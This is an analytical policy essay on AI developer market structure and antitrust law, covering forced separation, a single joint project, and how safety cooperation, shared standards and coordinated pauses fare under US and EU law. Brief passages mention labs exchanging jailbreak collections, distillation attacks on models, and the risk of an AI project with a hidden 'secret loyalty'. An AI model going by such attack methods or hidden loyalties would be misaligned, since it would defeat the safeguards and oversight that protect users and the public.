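Forcing a developer to give its model away could either intensify racing or reduce it. Competitors would catch up faster, but the developer would gain less from being first. It would also have less revenue to spend on safety. These arguments hardly matter for a model that could help people cause mass casualties, because the harm from spreading it would outweigh any gain in competition.

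### Exclusive deals and shared directors

Bans on exclusive deals look like the safest remedy. A developer with several suppliers can survive losing one and can more easily refuse a supplier that wants it to release a model early. According to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

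Long contracts, however, let a cloud company charge less, because it can build data centers with some confidence that somebody will pay for them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that when Anthropic needed extra capacity quickly, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to a loss of $567 million in the next, mostly because of expensive short-term computing. A ban on exclusivity avoids most of this cost if it still allows long contracts.

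A rule against shared directors does even less harm to safety, because developers have better ways to exchange safety information. Someone who sits on the boards of two developers could spread good safety practices, but could just as easily pass on prices or release plans.

### Anthropic without its cloud investors

In November 2026, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of it and Google 13.7 percent after its planned stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Suppose a law then imposed a separation that required Amazon and Google to sell their shares and stop financing Anthropic, but let them keep selling it computing power.

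The forced sale would barely change control of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold shares without ordinary votes. The founders' company would have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake would generally choose a majority of the directors. The sale would create new voters, because a partner's shares generally gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer gets them. Those buyers might press for faster growth, but they could not outvote the founders.

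Anthropic would also lose up to $35 billion of promised financing, $15 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from Google (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It could manage without that money, since it had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A hurried sale might do more damage. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, Amazon's and Google's stakes would together be worth about $274 billion, more than four times the roughly $61 billion of shares in the planned offering. The law would have to allow years for the sale, or the share price could collapse and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money later.

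The immediate effect on safety spending would therefore be small. The sale might even slightly reduce the pressure to grow quickly, because Amazon releases its money in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

The supply contracts create much more pressure than the shares do. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. Spread evenly over the contracts, that is about $3 billion a month. If Anthropic delayed a new model for six months, it would still earn money from its old ones, but it would owe about $18 billion and its customers could leave at any time. An enforcer who wanted developers to be able to slow down might do more good by letting them postpone these payments during a safety delay than by making Amazon sell its stake.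 The cloud companies would then charge more to cover the risk of empty data centers.

The sale would probably make *racing* slightly worse. Google competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic succeeds. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.5 ahead has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the follower owned 13.7 percent of the leader, it would lose less if the leader won. The leader could then raise its safety level from 0.50 to 0.58, reducing the risk to 42 percent. A forced sale would undo this. The real effect is probably smaller, since Google also wants Gemini to succeed for the sake of its other products, but it should be in the same direction.

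*Oversight* would change little as long as Amazon and Google kept supplying the computing power, because they would still have records of how much Anthropic used. The sale would also weaken one of Amazon's reasons to lobby against rules that slow Anthropic down. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in a single quarter. But Amazon would still have a contract worth at least $110 billion, so it would hardly be neutral. Anthropic's own plans may affect oversight more than the sale would. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centers. The more of its work it moves there, the less any outside company will know about that work.

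A law that also cut off Anthropic's access to Amazon's computing power would be far more disruptive. Anthropic would have to replace that capacity in a tight market, probably at short-term prices, and decide how to divide what it had between customers, research on stronger models and safety work. Customers bring in revenue and stronger models keep the company competitive, so safety work could easily get a smaller share. Anthropic might also depend more on SpaceXAI, a rival developer that rents it computing power and will be able to cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The race to build stronger models might slow for a while after a setback to one of the leading developers, but the others would have little reason to use the time for safety.

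The same law would have had a much larger effect three years earlier, when Anthropic was small and cloud companies were among the few investors who could afford to fund it. Future startups like it would be in the same position. Separation may therefore do little to weaken today's leaders while making it harder for new companies to join them.

### One joint project

Some people would instead combine the leading Western developers into one public or publicly supervised project. Governments would have to set it up, because the companies could not merge on their own without coming close to a monopoly.

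Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the arguments. A single project would have no Western rivals to race. Pooling everyone's computing power might also increase the American lead over China, which would leave more time to stop and fix problems. If the lead grew from six months to twelve, the project could pause for most of a year without falling behind. Thieves would also have fewer security systems to break into, and government security agencies could help the project.

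Each of these benefits is uncertain. Teams inside the project might still race each other. China might combine its own developers in response, which would stop the American lead from growing. A project that politicians created to beat China would be harder to pause. Thieves would have fewer targets, but they would put much more effort into the one that remained.

Forethought's main objection to centralizing AI development in one project is that it would concentrate power. No competitor would have similar systems, fewer independent experts could expose a secret loyalty, and the project would be closely tied to the government. Customers might also get worse access to AI, since the project would not have to sell its best models to stay in business. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it stresses that it is very unsure. Forethought's *AGI and World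 Government* considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI progress accelerates so much that the first successful project becomes a world government in practice.

Supporters of a joint project can reply that dispersed development has its own dangers. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralized power, concedes that dispersed development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. The government could also add safeguards, such as limiting the project's right to lobby, publishing its risk assessments, and letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project became powerful enough to ignore them. Having many sellers would also restore price competition, but it wouldn't reduce shared flaws, because every seller would depend on the same model.

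Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project run by several countries. Several governments would be harder for one leader to control than a single government, but they might take longer to agree on a shutdown in an emergency.

Governments may be able to stop the race without merging the companies, which is the strongest reason to keep several of them. In Gan's illustrative figures, a rule binding all three developers would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, while removing one developer would reduce it only to 53 percent. A single project with the same total resources would move at roughly the pace set by the rule, since it would have no rival to beat. The rule would therefore achieve about as much as a merger, and the three companies could still expose each other's abuses. The case for a single project would be stronger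 if the companies could evade the rule by hiding their research.

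## Which kinds of safety cooperation could break antitrust law?

Most safety cooperation between AI developers is probably legal in the United States. The main exception is an agreement to pause. The legal risk rises as companies move from sharing what they know about dangers to deciding together what they will sell and when. Felstead expects courts to uphold most joint testing and incident sharing, if anyone challenges it at all. European law treats more kinds of informal contact as agreements, so companies there have to be careful at an earlier stage.

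Three imaginary developers, Adams, Baker and Clark, together sell 80 percent of the most capable AI models. They begin with modest cooperation and extend it each year.

### Incident reports and shared tests

In the first year, the three companies send each other reports of accidents and near misses. Baker reports that one of its agents deleted a customer's files after misreading an instruction, and explains how it fixed the fault. An American court would use the rule of reason, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not automatically illegal. The judge would ask whether the reports help them predict each other's prices, costs or release dates. Baker's report does not, so the legal risk is low. The risk would be higher if Baker added that the repair will delay its next model until March, because Adams and Clark would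 know they could wait until spring to cut prices or release something better.

Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) explains that exchanging information is less risky when the information is public, old or averaged over many companies. This doesn't help developers much, because a warning about a dangerous fault has to be recent and specific, but they can leave the commercial details out of the warning.

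Who gets the information also matters. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access to an early version of its Claude Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh warns that courts might treat this group, called Project Glasswing, as an illegal boycott, because Google can use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors can't. The legal risk probably depends on who chose the members. Anthropic can generally decide for itself who may use its model, but a joint decision by the members to keep their rivals out would be much harder to defend. Adams, Baker and Clark could mostly avoid this problem by sending their warnings to every developer that might need them.

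In the second year, the three developers test each other's models. The risk is still low if the models are already public, as they were when OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025. Testing an unreleased model is riskier because the tester learns what its competitor is about to sell. A court would ask what the testers found out, who else in their company heard about it, and whether someone other than a competitor could have done the work. Hua and Belfield think an independent research institute often could. If only a competitor can do the work, they recommend sharing no more than the tests require and barring the tester by contract from passing on what it learns. They are less optimistic about lending staff to a competitor, because people who work together every day tend to share more information than they should.

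Hua and Belfield consider it riskier still for a developer to give competitors a "heads-up" before releasing a model, so that they can object if they think the model is dangerous. The warning reveals a future plan and gives the companies an occasion to agree on a delay. Suppose a developer, Adams, shows a new model to its competitor Clark, and Clark replies that it could help criminals. Adams can decide on its own to postpone the release. But if Clark offers to hold back its own model in return, and Adams accepts, they have agreed to restrict output.

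Some terms would be illegal per se at any stage, such as a minimum price meant to pay for safety research. Felstead gives another example, in which two developers agree that one will sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

### A common safety standard

In the third year, Adams, Baker and Clark write a safety standard that lists the tests a model should pass before release and the safeguards it should have. American courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason, because standards can benefit customers by helping them compare products and trust that those products are safe. But a standard also steers customers away from products that don't meet it, so companies can use it against a competitor.

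The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of abuse in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel pipes, and a maker of plastic pipes asked the association to allow plastic ones too. Steel companies that feared the competition recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

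Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, argued that it had really been lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows competitors to do together. The Court disagreed because the vote took place in a private association where companies with a financial interest could outvote everyone else. It said private safety standards can be good for competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting them keeps such companies from biasing the result.

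A court would therefore ask Adams, Baker and Clark who wrote the standard, what evidence they used and whether other developers had a fair say. Suppose the standard requires a test that costs $50 million for each model, and a start-up's $2 million test finds the same dangers. The three large companies can afford the $50 million test but most of their smaller competitors can't, so the court would want to know why the three rejected the cheaper one.

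The risk also depends on what happens to a developer that ignores the standard. It is fairly low if the standard is voluntary and customers can decide whether it matters. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its gas burner, and that the association's member gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue under the per se rule. An agreement among cloud companies to refuse computing power to any developer without a safety certificate would be much like this, especially if those companies also made models.

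### One auditor for everyone

In the fourth year, the three developers hire the same auditor. If the auditor finds a dangerous capability in a model, its developer has to delay the model, and the other two have to stop work on similar models.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It also stops developers from publishing related research, and work resumes only after someone has investigated the danger and the developers have met certain safety thresholds. They described four versions, and Felstead assessed the risk of each under American law.

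| Version | What makes the developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable, probably under the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Less than for a pausing agreement, but still serious |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying the law |

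A developer can pause on its own without violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than that competitors behaved alike. If one developer pauses and another reads about it in the newspaper and pauses too, they have not broken the law. However, either can resume whenever it likes.

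The mutual auditor is meant to give the developers a firmer commitment without a contract between competitors. Adams, Baker and Clark each sign only with the auditor. A court could still find that they conspired, even though they can say that they never agreed to anything with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set a minimum ticket price for other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received it. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each had joined a plan that it knew depended on the rest. Adams, Baker and Clark would also each know that the auditor's plan depended on the other two signing.

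The court would also ask whose models the auditor can delay. If Baker's failed test delays only Baker's model, the risk is moderate, because each company has accepted a limit on its own product and the others can keep competing. The risk is high if Baker's failure also stops Adams and Clark, since one company's result then restricts everybody's output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason.

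### A signed agreement to pause

In the fifth year, Adams, Baker and Clark sign a contract to stop training and releasing more capable models for six months. A court would first ask whether the contract is simply an output restriction. If so, the court would normally apply the per se rule and find the contract illegal without considering the companies' safety reasons.

The leading case on output restrictions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of the University of Oklahoma* (1984). The NCAA, an association of American colleges, limited how many football games its members could show on television, and no college could appear more than six times in two years. The Court said that judges ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without further inquiry, but it made an exception because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on rules. It examined the NCAA's reasons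 under the rule of reason and rejected them. The justices respected the NCAA's role in amateur sport, but said that good motives don't make an agreement that harms competition lawful.

AI developers would have trouble using the same exception, because Adams can build and sell a model without any agreement with Baker, while a football team needs an opponent. Felstead suggests that courts might also avoid the per se rule because they have little experience with this type of agreement. The NCAA case is poor support for that idea, since the Court said that its decision did not rest on inexperience. It added in a footnote that agreements limiting price or output are usually harmful enough to condemn without studying the industry.

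The companies might do better to argue that a halt to training restricts research, not sales. But they train models to sell them, so a judge could easily see the halt as a delay in output. The argument would be even weaker if the contract stopped them from releasing finished models.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to explain why safety counts as a justification for their agreement. A society of engineers tried a similar defense in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding, so clients couldn't compare prices before choosing an engineer. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court didn't decide whether this was true, but held that Congress had chosen competition and that nobody could defend an agreement by arguing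 that competition itself was harmful. The Court reasoned that many ordinary products can kill people if badly made, and that an exception for all of them "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) also rejected a social-purpose argument in *NCAA v. Alston*, which concerned limits on education-related benefits for college athletes. It applied the rule of reason and disagreed that the test should be relaxed because the limits served a purpose beyond competition. Adams, Baker and Clark would therefore face a very high antitrust risk. They might avoid criminal charges, since prosecutors rarely bring them over new kinds of agreements that companies announce openly, but customers could still sue for damages.

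### Why an effective pause proves an agreement

A pause works only if each company believes the others have stopped. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The companies would also need a way to check on each other. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these same features would prove an illegal agreement.

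Plaintiffs in a price-fixing case often have to piece together an agreement from emails and suspicious price changes. In a case against Adams, Baker and Clark, the contract would show the agreement and its terms, and inspection reports would show that each company had kept to it. If the contract also made a company pay $1 billion for resuming training early, the penalty would show that the company might have wanted to compete and that the others had made competing too expensive.

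The NCAA could similarly punish members that broke its limits on televising games. When the University of Pennsylvania announced in 1951 that it would televise all its home games, the NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, and the four colleges due to play there refused to come. Pennsylvania gave in. The trial judge in the 1984 case called the NCAA a classic cartel, partly because it had this power to punish members.

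The companies could remove the penalties and inspections, but the pause would then probably collapse. It might also still violate section 1, because an agreement does not have to be enforceable or written down to do so. A pending class action will test whether public statements alone can amount to an agreement.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any like-minded project that nears artificial general intelligence first. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

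Hua and Belfield analyzed this promise under European law and concluded that it falls outside Article 101 as long as OpenAI made it alone. That could change if competitors published matching promises, because authorities might see the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding in public. Authorities might also treat OpenAI's promise as an invitation to competitors to match it, so Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to ask competitors to adopt similar clauses. If two companies agreed to make the promise, they could break European law as soon as they agreed, even if neither ever had to keep it.

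Carrying out the promise could be a separate violation. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, for example by moving its researchers to safety work, but assisting the leader requires the leader to accept the help. Felstead reaches the same conclusion under American law, because the two companies would have an agreement that removes one of them from the market.

The timing of the charter's promise makes this worse, because it takes effect when both companies are close to launching a product. Authorities worry most about cooperation at that stage, since customers are about to get a choice between the two. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating earlier and leaving some strong competitors outside the arrangement, though they admit that this conflicts with the promise's purpose. They also suggest that the assisting company keep its AI researchers and move them to safety work, since closing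 the whole program would remove more competition.

The promise in OpenAI's charter may never take effect. OpenAI hasn't said how it would decide whether another project shares its values or is close enough to success. Because the promise is this vague, it is hard to call the charter an agreement today, but competitors also have little reason to rely on it.

### Smog devices and diesel tanks

Antitrust authorities have twice taken action against carmakers for holding back technology together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog-reducing equipment. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents and research on pollution. The government said they had also agreed not to compete, so that no company would install a better device before the others were ready.

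According to the government, the companies also coordinated what they told regulators. In 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which meant new cars would need exhaust controls a year earlier. The carmakers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They settled the lawsuit in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the government's claims.

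The European Commission did reach a decision in its own case, in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had developed systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more of the liquid, or go longer between refills. For more than five years the companies agreed on the size of their tanks and how far a car should travel on one filling. Their cars could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but by agreeing, the companies assured each other that none of them would try to outdo the rest. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

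The Commission accused the companies of limiting technical development, which Article 101 prohibits, rather than of fixing prices. It found that the agreement restricted competition by its object, so it did not have to measure the effects. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, namely agreeing on the shape of the filler opening, discussing the quality of AdBlue, and developing software together.

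An AI pause would differ from both cases because AI developers would hold back the product that creates the danger, whereas the carmakers held back equipment that would have protected the public. But the rule against limiting technical development covers both kinds of restraint, and a safety agreement can break it in the same way the diesel agreement did. Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark agree to spend 1,000 hours testing each model. If the agreement sets a minimum, Baker can still spend 3,000 hours and advertise it. If they also agree not to do more than the standard requires, they have repeated the carmakers' mistake and made their models less safe. They would run a similar risk by jointly telling a regulator that a safeguard isn't ready when one of them could already install it.

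### How European law differs

European law counts more kinds of cooperation as an agreement. A gentlemen's agreement is enough, and so is a "concerted practice", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a formal deal. The early steps of the example are therefore somewhat riskier in Europe. A signed pause would probably restrict competition by its object. The EU's highest court took that view in 2008 of a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce capacity, even though the industry had far more capacity than it needed.

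Adams, Baker and Clark could still try to justify their pause under Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that they meet all four of its conditions.

The first condition is that the agreement must bring an improvement, such as technical progress, and greater safety can count as one. In 1994 the Commission approved a joint venture between two glassmakers, Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would protect drivers. But the glass was a new product with measurable advantages. The AI developers would have to prove that racing makes models more dangerous and that a pause would help, but competition authorities usually assume that rivalry improves quality. Hua and Belfield think ordinary cost savings would be easier to prove than safety gains.

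The second condition requires that consumers, meaning the customers in the affected market, get a fair share of the benefit. Suppose a pause costs each of 100 million European users €120, because they have to wait for a better model, but lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would cost each of the EU's 450 million residents €30,000. The expected benefit is €30 per resident, or €13.5 billion in total, which is more than the total cost of €12 billion. But each user loses €120 and gains only €30, so the agreement fails this condition.

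The third condition allows only indispensable restrictions. The companies would have to show that independent audits, or a delay for just the dangerous model, would not work as well as a pause by everyone. The fourth forbids them from eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products, which would be hard for companies with 80 percent of the market to satisfy. They could leave some strong competitors out of the pause, but those competitors might then take the lead, and the pause would achieve little.

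Hua and Belfield wrote before the Commission replaced its guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) in 2023. The new guidelines have a chapter on sustainability that allows companies to count benefits to society as a whole, such as cleaner air, but only the part that goes to customers in the affected market, so the pause in the example would still fail. The British authority is more generous about agreements to fight climate change, counting the benefits to all consumers in the United Kingdom. If it treated AI disasters the same way, the pause might pass this condition there.

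The 2023 guidelines are more useful for the common safety standard. The Commission is unlikely to object to a sustainability standard if the process is open and transparent and participation is voluntary. Companies must be free to go beyond the standard, they may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and outsiders must be able to use the result. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participating companies must have no more than 20 percent of the market. Adams, Baker and Clark have far more than 20 percent, so they would have to meet the condition on price and quality. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly, and their examples include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they were not written to address runaway AI.

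Rules that restrict competition can also fall outside Article 101 if they are needed for a legitimate purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court allowed the Dutch bar association to stop lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule reduced competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules. An AI industry body might argue that its safety rules also protect the public and go no further than they need to.

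That argument became harder to make in December 2023, when the court ruled on a case about the proposed European Super League in football. It held that *Wouters* cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, which a signed pause probably would be. *Wouters* might still help an open safety standard that has some incidental effect on competition. Even then, Adams, Baker and Clark would be regulating themselves, whereas the Dutch bar, as Hua and Belfield note, had legal authority to regulate its profession.

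### How a pause might survive in an American court

A court might treat AI differently because the danger is so much greater. Felstead acknowledges that catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who never bought the product, and that judges may be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a model fails a test. The engineers' case also involved risks to third parties, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer. But a client can hire a more careful engineer, whereas nobody can buy protection from another company's AI.

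The NCAA decision contains a better argument for the developers. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that colleges may agree not to pay athletes, because a college that adopted this rule alone might soon be unable to compete on the field. Careful AI developers say much the same about safety. They could argue that customers want a frontier model they can trust, and that no company can offer one while its competitors neglect safety. A judge who accepted this would treat the pause as helping to create a product and would apply the rule of reason.

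The developers could also argue that a pause increases output over time. Suppose they expect to sell models for another 20 years, and a disaster would end the whole business. A six-month halt would cost them one-fortieth of those sales. If it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points, expected sales would rise. This puts safety in terms that antitrust judges already use. But an appeals court in the NCAA case rejected one of the association's arguments because it amounted to saying that competition would destroy the market. The developers would also need experts who could defend their estimate of the reduction in risk under cross-examination.

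A few courts have been willing to consider social justifications. In the early 1990s the Justice Department sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court told the trial judge to take the universities' reasons more seriously, including their claim that the agreement let more poor students attend. The court could treat wider access as a benefit to customers, which is easier to fit into antitrust law than a benefit to the general public.

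A narrow pause would therefore have a much better chance in court than a general one. It might cover only models with a specific dangerous capability, rely on an independent tester, leave existing products on sale and end automatically after 60 days. A judge could compare it with less restrictive alternatives and see that the companies were still competing on everything else. Some court might uphold it, but the precedents make it more likely to lose than win.

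## Has fear of antitrust law kept developers from cooperating?

Antitrust law has probably made cooperation between AI developers slower and narrower, but the evidence that it is the main obstacle is much weaker. Developers have cooperated in several ways despite the law, and most people who blame it want Congress or the enforcers to change or clarify it.

### Testimony and legal advice

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. On June 4, 2026, he testified under oath to a House subcommittee about foreign developers that distill American models. He said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Its members had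 not discussed how to counter it.

Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He wanted it to cover export controls as well as antitrust, so antitrust was not the only legal worry.

Developers have been asking for such guidance since at least 2024. That year Anthropic told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that regulators should explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits, as Felstead reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane. These appeals show that the companies want guidance, but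 they would be stronger evidence that fear of antitrust law has prevented cooperation if they described projects that the companies' lawyers had stopped.

Schnabel and Crane also quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. It predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees of different companies. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers have since said much the same in off-the-record meetings.

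Fear of antitrust law could keep developers from cooperating even if no lawyer ever refuses a request. Suppose an engineer discovers a trick that defeats her model's safeguards and would probably work on a competitor's model too. Calling her counterpart there would take ten minutes, but getting legal approval might take two weeks, so she goes back to her own work. Because nobody rejected a proposal, the company has no record that the law deterred anything. Felstead points out that the fear can have this effect even if the call would have been legal.

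### The distillation example

Distillation is a good test case because several companies each hold part of the information needed to stop it. A foreign developer can open accounts with all of them under false pretenses and train a model on the answers it collects from theirs. The new model gains much of the originals' ability without their safeguards. Meserole told the subcommittee that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now perhaps four to six, and he thinks distillation is part of the reason.

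If Adams, Baker and Clark, the three imaginary developers, each investigate any group of linked accounts that sends more than a million requests a week, a copier that needs 2.4 million answers a week can take 800,000 from each company without triggering an investigation. If the three compared their records, they would see that the same networks had sent all 2.4 million requests.

Just Security lists some of the signals the companies could compare, including details of suspicious accounts, the networks requests come from, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. The list draws on work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. If two companies' hashes match, they know they received the same prompt without having to show it to each other. But changing one word produces a different hash, so a careful copier can avoid a match,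 and the companies need the other signals too.

Like incident reports, these signals carry little antitrust risk if the companies leave out commercial details. The risk is higher if the companies agree to close the same accounts. A university laboratory that they wrongly suspected would lose access to all three models at once and might sue, alleging an illegal boycott. The companies can reduce this risk by sharing the signals but letting each company decide which accounts to close.

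The riskiest response is for companies to agree to limit their releases. If Adams offers its new model only to trusted partners for three months, while Baker sells an equally good one to everybody, the copier can use Baker's. Adams loses three months of wider sales and barely delays the copying. The delay works only if every company with a comparable model joins in, and a court might treat that agreement as an output restriction.

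The companies therefore seem much more cautious than the law is likely to require. Meserole described hesitation over discussing how to identify distillation, which is about the legally safest step they could take. Commercial interest does not explain this hesitation well, because every developer loses sales when somebody copies its model. His testimony is thus better evidence that fear of antitrust law deters cooperation than a general complaint about the law would be.

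Two months before the hearing, however, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Both accounts could be true if, on legal advice, the companies exchanged only a narrow set of signals. In that case, Schnabel and Crane's claim that American companies are not working together to stop distillation is too strong.

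More cooperation might not benefit customers either. The measures that keep dangerous abilities away from criminals also protect American developers from cheaper competitors. ProMarket published a warning that the companies' joint work on cyber defense could become a front for a cartel, and some of the lawyers' caution may be preventing that.

### The cooperation that has happened

The Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum launched. They and their lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives information may use it only for purposes such as testing models for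 dangers or improving safeguards, as Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have since used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and information about security weaknesses. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it has published few details, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies share or how quickly.

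The year of preparation suggests that the law slowed the companies down, although the lawyers also had to protect trade secrets. But the timing suggests that legal uncertainty was not the main obstacle. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance. The members still signed their agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. This is only modest evidence, because the agreement was probably almost finished by December.

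In that joint evaluation, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only public models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. This is a guess, and there is also an obvious commercial reason, since few companies want a competitor to examine a product before launch. The two companies were protecting their products from each other even while they cooperated on safety. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

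The talks of September 2026 are the best evidence that fear of antitrust law does not always stop developers from cooperating. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

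Four consumers sued on September 18. Their complaint uses Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Whatever the court decides, company lawyers now have a reason to discourage both cooperation and public requests for permission to cooperate. The lawsuit could make fear of antitrust law a stronger deterrent than it was when Meserole testified.

### The enforcement record

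No American or European authority appears to have taken action against AI developers for cooperating on safety. The American government has encouraged them to cooperate against distillation attacks. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate better against these attacks, according to Just Security.

This record should reassure companies about federal enforcers, but it doesn't prove their fears are unfounded. The lack of cases may be because the cooperation so far has been lawful, or because companies have avoided riskier forms of it. Private and state lawsuits also remain possible.

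Cybersecurity provides some independent evidence. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said they did not believe antitrust law was, or should be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Enforcers have little reason to exaggerate how much their own laws discourage useful work, so this finding is more credible than a similar complaint from an AI developer. It shows that legal caution can deter such sharing, but not how much it deters AI developers.

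### Commercial interest and personal rivalry

Critics think developers are using antitrust law as an excuse. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the companies' call for an antitrust exemption, which the article's summary calls "a ruse". According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chairman Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development.

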